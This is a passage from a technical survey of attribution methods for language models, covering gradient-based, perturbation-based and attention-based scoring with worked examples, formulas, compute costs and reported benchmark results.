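The last column is the completeness gap, the absolute difference between the sum of the scores and $f(x) - f(x')$. Besides the scores, it needs only the target's values at the two ends of the path, so the check takes almost no extra compute. It must use the raw signed scores, since taking absolute values can change their sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend increasing the number of steps whenever the gap is too large.

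The zero baseline may need extra care in recent decoders. According to Ferrando and colleagues, modern transformers rescale the vectors before each block, and models such as Llama 2 do this by dividing each vector by its root mean square. Halving an embedding's length therefore barely changes the input to the first block. Much of the change in the target may happen close to the baseline, where only a few of the evenly spaced steps fall.

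A small gap doesn't prove that the individual scores are accurate, because a score that is too high can offset one that is too low. Comparing the scores at $m$ and $2m$ steps catches some of these cases. A small gap also doesn't show that the baseline was sensible. In the BERT experiment, going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed most results very little. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient × input in all nine test conditions, and the extra steps did not make up for the uninformative baseline.

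### Paths between tokens

The embeddings of a vocabulary are separate points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A straight line from the zero vector to the embedding of "un" starts at a point that isn't a token's embedding and generally passes through no other token's embedding on the way. Starting from the mask token makes the first point a real embedding, but the points in between are still mixtures of two embeddings. The model never received such mixtures in training, so its gradients at these points may have little to do with how it handles text.

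Ferrando and colleagues mention two adaptations of integrated gradients to text. The first, discretized integrated gradients (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real tokens. Starting from the actual word, the method repeatedly picks a nearby token in the vocabulary as the next stop, then adjusts that token's embedding so that no dimension moves away from the baseline. The resulting points are near real embeddings but usually not exactly on them. Completeness still holds in the limit because the path has the same two ends. But the method picks the stops for each word separately, so the chosen tokens may not form a sensible sentence together.

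Enguehard (2023) proposed sequential integrated gradients, which moves one word at a time from the baseline to its actual embedding while keeping the rest of the sentence intact. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words at once, so the context is distorted too. In both methods, the path still passes through embeddings that match no real token.

This change brings back saturation. In the example, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 1 keeps the sum at 1 or more, so the function doesn't change and $x_1$ scores zero. By the same reasoning, so does $x_2$. Completeness now holds only for each token separately, meaning that the entries for token $i$ add up to $f(x)$ minus the value of $f$ with only that token at its baseline. Two forward passes would give this total directly, so the gradients add information only if the analyst needs a separate score for each embedding entry,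 for instance to compute the length of the score vector.

### Averaging out noise with SmoothGrad

Ferrando and colleagues list a further weakness of gradients, called shattering, in which they vary erratically between nearby inputs. A score taken at a single point may then be partly accidental. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times, computes the attribution each time and averages the results:

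$$\mathrm{SG}_{i,j}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{i,j}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $A$ is any underlying method, such as the plain gradient or integrated gradients, $K$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Averaging may not fix saturation. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the example at (1, 1), almost every noisy copy still has a sum above 1, so the average gradient remains practically zero. When $A$ is integrated gradients, the averaged scores add up to the average target over the noisy inputs minus the target at the baseline, so their sum may differ slightly from the original total even with many integration steps.

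### What the methods cost

The compute required depends mostly on how many points the method computes gradients at. As in forced decoding, one forward pass over the finished text yields the targets for all $T$ generated tokens. Each target needs its own backward pass, so the minimum compute is as follows.

| Method | One generated token | Separate scores for an answer of $T$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
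| Gradient, gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, $T$ backward |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward, $m$ backward | $m$ forward, $mT$ backward |
| SmoothGrad over plain gradients | $K$ forward, $K$ backward | $K$ forward, $KT$ backward |
| SmoothGrad over integrated gradients | $Km$ forward, $Km$ backward | $Km$ forward, $KmT$ backward |

For an answer of 200 tokens, the plain gradient needs one forward and 200 backward passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 forward and 10,000 backward passes, or 10,000 of each if the software reruns the model for every generated token. Sequential integrated gradients multiplies the number of passes by the number of input tokens, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 50 steps takes 50,000 passes in each direction for a single output token. An analyst who needs only one set of scores for the whole answer can use the answer's total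 log-probability as the target, which takes as many passes as scoring one generated token.

Memory is often the tighter limit, because the computer must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites the extra computation and memory as a reason to look for methods that need less of both. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) used only 16 steps, processed eight at a time, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as a compromise between stable scores and memory use. Gradient methods also require access to the model's weights, so outside analysts can't use them on models available only through a company's interface.

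### Findings in large decoders

Huang and Chan's results suggest that a more elaborate gradient formula doesn't always give better scores at computationally practical settings. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three classification and two text-generation datasets. On both models and both of their faithfulness measures, the average results for the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients were within 0.015 of each other. This is weak evidence against integrated gradients, since the 16 steps they used may leave a sizeable completeness gap. They also describe gradient scores as sparse, with a few tokens receiving most of the weight, and warn that noise can accumulate over the steps of text generation.

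The choice of which output to take the gradient of may matter as much as averaging the gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* reports that, in tests that removed tokens, gradient scores for the full predicted distribution and for the model's confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

In next-word prediction, the latest tokens receive much of the attribution. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) gave seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters passages of up to about 740 words from a Harry Potter novel. They applied integrated gradients to each model's loss on the next word, with a zero baseline and 20 steps. The highest-scoring words that together made up 60% of the total score clustered sharply at the end of the passage, with a smaller peak at the beginning. The pattern was broadly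 the same in the five transformers and in the two models built wholly or partly on a different design.

A model has good reason to rely on recent words, because the last few largely determine which grammatical forms can come next. Proietti and colleagues found that the high-scoring words for this task tended to carry syntactic information. They suggest that the way transformers encode position, or patterns in the training text, could also favour words at the two ends of the input. As a result, the last words of a prompt may rank near the top of a chart for almost any output, including outputs whose content came from much earlier. Contrasting the output with a foil can reduce this effect.

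Gradient scores seem to be high near the position being predicted rather than near the end of the text. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) examined masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden positions instead of always writing from left to right. When the question with the masked answer was at the right end of the context, gradient scores were high for nearby examples and for the earliest ones. When the question was at the left end, scores were again high for nearby examples but did not peak again at the far end.

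Some positional patterns are less trustworthy. In Llama 3.2 1B, Proietti and colleagues found peaks at several distances from the end of the text with both integrated gradients and gradient × input. The peaks disappeared with SmoothGrad, shorter passages or a different set of stories, and they did not appear in a similar Qwen model. Proietti and colleagues attribute them to an interaction between the text and the context length that raw gradients amplify, rather than to a stable feature of the model. In Mamba 1.4B, which uses no attention, integrated gradients instead missed the peak at the beginning of the passage that gradient × input and SmoothGrad both found.

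## Scores from removing or masking parts of the input

Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the target, instead of predicting it from a gradient. They only run the model forward, so they don't need access to its weights, and the change can be as large as removing a whole paragraph.

### Leaving one token out

The simplest perturbation method, called leave-one-out, occlusion or feature ablation, removes one token at a time. It works as follows for a prompt $x$ and a reply that the model has already written.

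1. Run the model on the prompt and the reply, and record the target $f(x)$.
2. Remove or replace token $i$ of the prompt, which gives the changed prompt $x_{\setminus i}$.
3. Run the model on the changed prompt followed by the same reply, and record $f(x_{\setminus i})$.
4. Take the drop in the target as the token's score, $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$.
5. Put the token back and repeat the procedure for the next one.

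The reply has to stay the same for every changed prompt. If the model wrote a new reply each time, the replies would soon diverge, and their later tokens could not be compared.

In the waiter example, suppose the logit of "rude" is 6 for the full prompt. If it falls to 4.6 when a mask token replaces "un", the score of "un" is 1.4. If it rises to 6.6 when the mask replaces "help", the score of "help" is −0.6. Each score is a signed difference between two logits, and anyone can reproduce it by repeating the two runs.

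### Ways to make a token absent

The scores depend on whether the second step deletes the token or masks it. Deleting "un" leaves "The waiter was helpful and", which reads naturally but has the opposite meaning, so the logit of "rude" might fall much further than it does with a mask. Deleting "help" leaves "unful", which is not a word. Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier, and the tokenizer may split the shortened text differently. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both side effects by leaving the token in place and changing the attention mask so that no position can attend to it.

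| Change | What "absent" means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | the text never contained it | later tokens move, and words may split differently |
| Insert a mask or padding token | something stood here, but the model can't see what | the model may not have learned to read the symbol this way |
| Block attention to the token | no position can use it | the model may never have met such a gap |
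| Insert one chosen word | the text contained that word instead | the score depends on the word |
| Average over random words | an arbitrary word stood here | many of the words won't fit the sentence |
| Average over words that fit the context | the word is unknown, but its surroundings are known | a predictable word scores close to zero |

The last two rows correspond to two definitions that Sarpong and Commey distinguish. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that stay and $x_S$ their values. The marginal value draws the missing tokens $X'_{\bar S}$ without regard to the ones that stay. The conditional value averages over complete texts $X$ that contain $x_S$:

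$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The two agree in general only if the features are independent of each other, and words in a sentence are not. In the prompt about Dave from Palm Coast, Florida, a random replacement for "Coast" might give "Palm Seventeen". A replacement that fits the context would often be "Coast" again, so the target would barely change and "Coast" would score close to zero, even if the model relied on it heavily.

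Miglani and colleagues let the analyst supply a single replacement or a set to draw from, such as common first names in place of "Dave". They advise against perturbing "Palm" alone, because the result would name a city that doesn't exist in Florida.

### When two tokens carry the same evidence

Like the plain gradient, leave-one-out fails on the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. At (1, 1), setting either input to 0 leaves the result at 1, so both inputs score zero. The same can happen when a prompt states a fact twice, because the model can still use one statement of the fact when the other is removed.

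The opposite error occurs when the output depends on both inputs being present. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), setting either input to 0 lowers the result from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the product is only 1 higher at (1, 1) than at (0, 0).

Both errors arise because leave-one-out tests a token only when every other token is present. Shapley values, introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, also test it when other tokens are missing. The method starts with all $n$ tokens absent, adds them one by one in some order, and credits each token with the change in the target when it is added. A token's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

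The two inputs to $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ can come in either order. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the result from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, the credits are swapped, so each input averages $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. For the product, the first input adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each input again averages 0.5. In both cases the scores add up to 1, the total change.

With $v(S)$ as the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and $N$ as the set of all tokens, the formula is

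$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what token $i$ adds to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens come before $i$ in a random order. Leave-one-out keeps only the term in which $S$ contains every other token.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties: the scores add up to the total change, interchangeable tokens get equal scores, a token that never changes the target gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two targets are the same weighted sum of each target's scores. Because of the last property, the analyst can get contrastive scores by subtracting one target's scores from the other's, as with integrated gradients. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between a mask and a sampled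 word.

### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

The exact formula requires computing the target for all $2^n$ subsets of tokens. The seven tokens of the waiter prompt have 128 subsets, and twenty tokens have more than a million. In practice the analyst draws $M$ random orders of the tokens and averages each token's credits. The estimate is unbiased and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Within each order the credits add up exactly to the total change, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Completeness therefore holds even for a single order, so checking it doesn't show whether $M$ is large enough.

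Miglani and colleagues applied Shapley values to a prompt that asked a model to label a film review as positive or negative. The prompt contained four labelled example reviews, and the baseline was the same prompt without them. The review to be labelled was clearly positive, but all four examples had negative scores for the answer "Positive", totalling about −0.56. The only positive example, "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", had the lowest score, −0.28.

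*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by replacing the model with a simpler predictor. This predictor stores the tokens of the context and predicts each token of the reply from the most similar stored entries. An algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for this kind of predictor in polynomial time, but they describe the language model only to the extent that the predictor behaves like it.

### LIME

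LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the results of many random perturbations. Each perturbation has a mask $z$, a list with a 1 for every token that stays and a 0 for every token that the analyst removes. The analyst runs the language model on each masked prompt $x_z$ and finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda R(w).$$

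The weight $w_i$ is the score of token $i$. The function $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to masks that leave most of the prompt intact, and the penalty $\lambda R(w)$ keeps the weights small or sets many of them to zero.

The choice of $\pi$ changes the scores considerably. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ returns 0 when both inputs are absent and 1 otherwise. If all four masks have equal weight and there is no penalty, the best fit gives each input a score of 0.5. If the weights are instead 1 for the full input, 0.5 for each mask with one input missing, and 0.1 for the empty input, each score falls to 0.2. As the weight of the empty input approaches zero, so do the scores, and LIME then fails in the same way as leave-one-out.

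KernelSHAP uses the same kind of fit to compute Shapley values. (SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations.) It has no penalty, and it weights a mask that keeps $k$ of the $n$ tokens by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{k}\, k\,(n - k)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the full and the empty prompt, so the fit has to match the target exactly at both. In the example, the scores must then add up to 1, and a score of 0.5 for each input best fits the two remaining masks. KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values when it uses all possible masks, and an estimate when it uses only a sample.

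### ReAGent

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) presents a perturbation method for models that generate text. It replaces input tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, an older language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The method starts with random scores and repeats the following steps for one generated token.

1. Pick 30% of the context tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
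2. Measure how far the probability of the generated token falls. Call the drop $\Delta p$.
3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others by the same amount, $\log\frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$. If the probability rose instead, $\Delta p$ is negative and the changes are reversed.
4. Apply the softmax function, so that the scores are positive and add up to 1.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the generated token is still among the model's top three predictions.

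Suppose the first round replaces "The" and "un", and the probability of "rude" falls from 0.72 to 0.22. The drop of 0.5 adds $\log 3$, or about 1.1, to both tokens' scores before the softmax, although "The" probably didn't contribute to the drop. Later rounds combine "The" with other tokens and should correct this. But the process may stop before they do, because the stopping rule only tests whether the top 30% of tokens are enough for the prediction, not whether they are in the right order. The final scores also can't show that a token made the prediction less likely, because such a token gets a score near zero.

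Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods, including integrated gradients, attention weights and LIME, on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The models completed sentences with a related word, answered questions about short stories and continued biographies. ReAGent's scores were consistently the most faithful. However, the prompts averaged only 35 to 50 tokens, and the tests blanked out random entries of the token embeddings, producing inputs as unnatural as those ReAGent is designed to avoid. The source of the replacements seems to matter, because two alternatives to RoBERTa performed poorly.

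### MExGen

Perturbing a long document one token at a time takes a lot of computation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes MExGen, a framework that first scores whole sentences or paragraphs, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores again. The rest stay whole, which keeps the number of units small. A grammatical parser determines the phrases. The analyst can exclude parts of the prompt that are of no interest, such as the label "Context:".

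MExGen also addresses the case where a company's interface returns only text. Without logits there is no obvious target, so the framework uses a scalarizer, a function that turns a text reply into a number. When the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$ given the changed input $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

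When only the model's text is available, the model writes a new reply to each changed input, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new reply is to the original one. It can compute the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the two replies. BERTScore also compares representations, while BARTScore uses a separate model to compute how probable the original reply is given the new one. Another scalarizer uses a model trained on logical inference to check whether one reply follows from the other. All of these are coarser than a log-probability. If removing a sentence makes the original reply less probable but the model still writes the same words, the sentence scores zero. If the model picks its words at random, the reply may change even though the removed sentence didn't matter.

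The framework can use leave-one-out or either of two versions of the methods above that need less computation. L-SHAP estimates a unit's Shapley value by removing only its near neighbours along with it. C-LIME limits the number of masks to a multiple of the number of units, such as ten times, and removes only a few units at once. Both versions handle repeated evidence less well than the full methods. If two distant sentences state the same fact, L-SHAP never removes both at once, and C-LIME does so only by chance.

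Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries of news articles from the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail datasets and on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. They compared it with PartitionSHAP, which groups neighbouring tokens automatically, and gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model calls. They judged each set of scores by perturbing the highest-ranked tokens first, up to 20% of the text, and measuring the area under the curve of the resulting change. Larger values are better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

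| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart (306 million parameters) | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large (770 million) | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

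C-LIME came first or tied for first in four of the five rows. Its lead over PartitionSHAP was large for DistilBart but small for the other two models. That lead could come partly from better units rather than a better algorithm, but C-LIME also beat ordinary LIME in the one setting where LIME could run on the same units. Leave-one-out did nearly as well as C-LIME with DistilBart but fell behind PartitionSHAP with Flan-UL2, the largest model. All three models are small by current standards, and none is a decoder-only chat model.

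The choice of scalarizer also affected the ranking of the units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability whenever probabilities are available, because scores based on it performed well regardless of which scalarizer they used for the test. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERTScore came closest to log-probability.

They also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, who compared highlighted versions of XSUM articles. The participants thought BERTScore explained the summaries better than log-probability, and C-LIME better than L-SHAP. They had no significant preference between sentence scores and scores that mixed sentences with phrases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that explanations may therefore be no worse with text-only access in some cases. That seems too generous, since the participants could judge only plausibility, meaning whether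 the highlights looked right, and log-probability did better in the automated tests.

### Model calls for a prompt of 1,000 tokens

The table below lists the number of forward runs needed to score a prompt of 1,000 tokens. For the coarse-to-fine rows, the prompt has 40 sentences, and the analyst splits three of them into 20 words each. The second round then has the 37 remaining sentences and 60 words, or 97 units.

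| Method | Forward runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^{1000}$, about $10^{301}$ |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 99,902 |
| L-SHAP on tokens, with one neighbour on each side | about 4,000 |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, ten masks per token | 10,000 |
| ReAGent | about 2 per update, with no fixed number of updates |
| Leave-one-out, coarse to fine | 101 |
| C-LIME, coarse to fine, ten masks per unit | 1,370 |

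LIME can use fewer masks, and common software draws a few thousand regardless of prompt length. But without a regularization penalty, a fit with 1,000 weights and an intercept needs at least 1,001 different masks to have a unique solution.

Most of these methods have an advantage over gradients when the reply is long, because the same runs give prompt scores for every reply token. Leave-one-out can use its 1,001 runs for all 200 tokens of a reply, whereas gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each token. ReAGent loses this advantage because it updates its scores for one generated token at a time. The text-only scalarizers lose it too, because the model must write a whole new reply for every changed prompt.

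### The problem of unnatural inputs

Most of these runs use prompts unlike anything in the model's training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the measured effect therefore reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the token contributed. If the logit of "rude" falls when a mask replaces "un", the model may have lost evidence or reacted to a strange symbol. Shapley values are the most exposed to this problem because, in every random order, about half the runs use a prompt with more than half of its tokens missing, while leave-one-out changes only one token per run.

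One reply is that the model's response to a strange prompt is still its real behaviour. Miglani and colleagues see this as an advantage of perturbation over gradients, though they accept that outputs for unnatural text may be inaccurate. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) concedes that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model, so its outputs can't be used to correct the first model's. The paper still objects that the scores may not mean what readers expect. If someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then replaces a word with a mask, the response depends on whatever tendencies the model had before that training, because the training data never included the mask. A reader who thinks the score reflects what the model learned about sentiment would be misled.

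Another approach is to keep the changed text natural by swapping one city for another, drawing replacements from a language model, or removing a self-contained part. For instance, removing an example review from a prompt leaves an ordinary prompt. But replacements add new information. Changing "waiter" to "chef" both removes the waiter and adds a chef, and the score combines the two effects.

The most thorough solution is to train the model on masked text so that it treats a mask as missing information. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tested this on classifiers built from models pretrained to fill in masks. When every word is masked, the best strategy is to guess the most common label. After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifiers did worse than this, which shows that they no longer treated masks as missing information. Fine-tuning on a mixture of masked and unmasked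 text solved the problem without lowering accuracy on normal text. It usually took at most twice as many passes over the data, and training was unstable on two of the tasks.

Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to pretraining with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. During training, the share of masked tokens in each block of text varies from none to all. They define a token's attribution as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces it, but they compute the scores with integrated gradients along a path from the mask embedding to the token's embedding. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, although they describe the whole path as a series of states it was trained on.

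Most decoder models never see a mask token in training, so inserting one doesn't have the same justification. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces words with a mask embedding, as in "He is a [MASK] hand", and claims that this removes the word's meaning without taking the input outside the training distribution. The claim holds only if the model has learned what the mask means. Fine-tuning could teach the model this, but the scores would then explain the fine-tuned model instead of the one that wrote the reply.

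## Scores from attention and from splitting up the model's computation

A transformer moves information between positions only through attention. Several methods therefore derive attribution scores from the attention weights, which are available after a single forward pass. The weights are poor scores by themselves, so these methods try to correct them. Other methods divide the model's output into one term for each input token.

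### What an attention weight measures

An attention block contains several heads, which do the same kind of computation with different learned matrices. Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ when it enters the layer. From these vectors, a head computes a query $q_i$ for position $i$, and a key $k_j$ and a value for every position $j$ up to $i$. The attention weight depends on how well the query matches the key:

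$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}.$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights for position $i$ are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is $\sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value after multiplication by the head's output matrix. A position's contribution therefore depends on both its attention weight and $f(x_j)$, as this invented example shows.

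| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| un | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

The head gives "and" four times as much attention as "un", but "un" contributes a vector three times as long.

Attention weights also leave out most of the network. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "ful" may already contain information from "un" and "help", so a large weight on that position doesn't show that the token "ful" mattered. The residual path adds the attention block's output to the vector already at the position, so the position keeps its own information whatever the attention weights are. The feed-forward blocks then change the result.

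Attention weights are also the same whichever output word the analyst wants to explain, whether "rude" or "friendly", and they can't show that a token made a word less likely.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions across a variety of language tasks. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores, and very different sets of weights could produce equivalent predictions. If a model makes the same prediction with most of its attention on "waiter" as on "unhelpful", the weights alone can't show which word the prediction depended on.

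Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to include the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time:

- replace the attention weights with uniform ones
- measure how much the weights vary between training runs
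- reuse frozen weights in a diagnostic model
- train a whole model to use different attention

Alternative weights existed, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation.

Both papers can be right, because learned attention weights may carry useful information about which words matter even if other weights would give the same prediction. The disagreement between attention and gradients is weaker evidence against attention, because gradients can be wrong too. But neither paper shows that an attention weight measures a token's contribution to the prediction, and a transformer has many layers of attention to account for.

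Evidence from transformers is less favourable to raw weights. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested BERT on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the hidden word is "do" and "pictures" determines its form. BERT predicted the right form 96% of the time, but its raw attention weights identified the deciding word less well than random scores did.

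### Measuring the length of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed including the missing factor by measuring the length of the weighted vector:

$$\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{i,j}\, \|f(x_j)\|.$$

They applied this norm to BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token between passages, although changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. The norms suggest this is because the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69), so the token contributes little. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and nearly absent for ordinary tokens (−0.06). Frequent words also had shorter vectors, but their attention weights showed no such pattern.

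The norm measures the size of a contribution to one head's output, or to one layer's output if the analyst adds the heads' vectors before taking the norm. It ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both receive high scores.

A follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), added the residual path and the normalisation step to the calculation. It compared how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions with how much comes from the position itself. Other positions contributed well below half, so a single attention block mixes in less context than its attention weights alone suggest.

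### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed the problem of multiple layers. Their method, attention rollout, treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that moves between two positions. Let $A_\ell$ be the matrix of weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, which represents the residual path. Rollout gives the two equal shares and multiplies the layers together:

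$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5 A_\ell + 0.5 I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1.$$

The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the sum of the scores of all paths from input token $j$ to the final vector at position $i$. The score of a path is the product of the proportions along it.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then compared attention scores with leave-one-out scores on 2,000 sentences. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with leave-one-out was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. A related method, attention flow, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow. Its correlation was 0.70, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it impractical for long prompts.

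In decoders, rollout is biased towards early tokens. The first position can attend only to itself, so it passes information to later positions but never receives any from them. Suppose a text has two tokens and the second gives 60% of its attention to the first in every layer. With the residual path included, the second token keeps a share of $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7$ per layer. The first token's rollout score at the second position is then $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$ after two layers and $1 - 0.7^{12}$, or about 0.99, after twelve. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for how many positions each token can attend to.

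*AtMan* (2023), which presents a method that manipulates attention and measures the effect, also tested rollout on a generative model. The study appended the answer to the prompt and used only the attention from the answer's positions, so that the scores would relate to that answer. On SQuAD questions, rollout had an average precision of 23.1 out of 100 at finding the relevant text, against 73.7 for AtMan. On images, high rollout scores were concentrated on the last two image patches, possibly because the model can attend only to earlier positions. This distortion seems different from the bias towards the first token, but it also reflects the method more than the input.

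Rollout's equal shares conflict with the evidence that attention usually changes a vector by less than half. Rollout also reduces each interaction to one positive number, which discards the direction of the vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation that rollout describes, not for exactly how the model's hidden vectors change.

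### ALTI

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the output of an attention block as a sum of vectors, one from each position, plus a bias. The residual path is part of the position's own vector. Let $y_i$ be the block's output at position $i$ and $T_i(x_j)$ the vector from position $j$. ALTI measures how close the two are:

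$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. It is less sensitive than the Euclidean length to a few very large entries, which transformer vectors often have.

For example, the vectors (4, 2), (2, 0) and (−2, −1) add up to (4, 1). Scoring by ordinary length ranks the last vector above (2, 0), although it points away from the sum. In ALTI, the numerators are 4, 2 and 0, so the scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The zero is better than a high score, but it doesn't show that the vector opposes the others.

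The scores for one layer form a matrix $C_\ell$. The product $C_L \cdots C_1$ gives the scores for the input tokens. These scores estimate how much of each token is present in a final vector, but not whether that information raised the logit of a particular word.

In their main test, which used only classifiers, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà removed high-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the average drop was 0.32 with ALTI, 0.22 with the best version of integrated gradients, and 0.07 with rollout. ALTI also produced the largest average drop on the other datasets and on two related models.

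### Value zeroing

Value zeroing uses a small intervention inside a layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's outputs. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the original output at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the new one, the score is

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i\big).$$

The keys and queries stay the same, so the attention weights do not change. Removing the whole input vector of token $j$ would change them, and the score would then mix the effect of losing the token's content with the effect of redistributing attention. The comparison uses the layer's final output, so it also includes the feed-forward block, the residual paths and the normalisation.

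In the test with deciding words, value zeroing gave the deciding word more weight than the other attention-based methods did across all of BERT's layers. The norm-based method with the residual path made it look as if the model barely used that word, so leaving out the feed-forward block can lead to a wrong conclusion.

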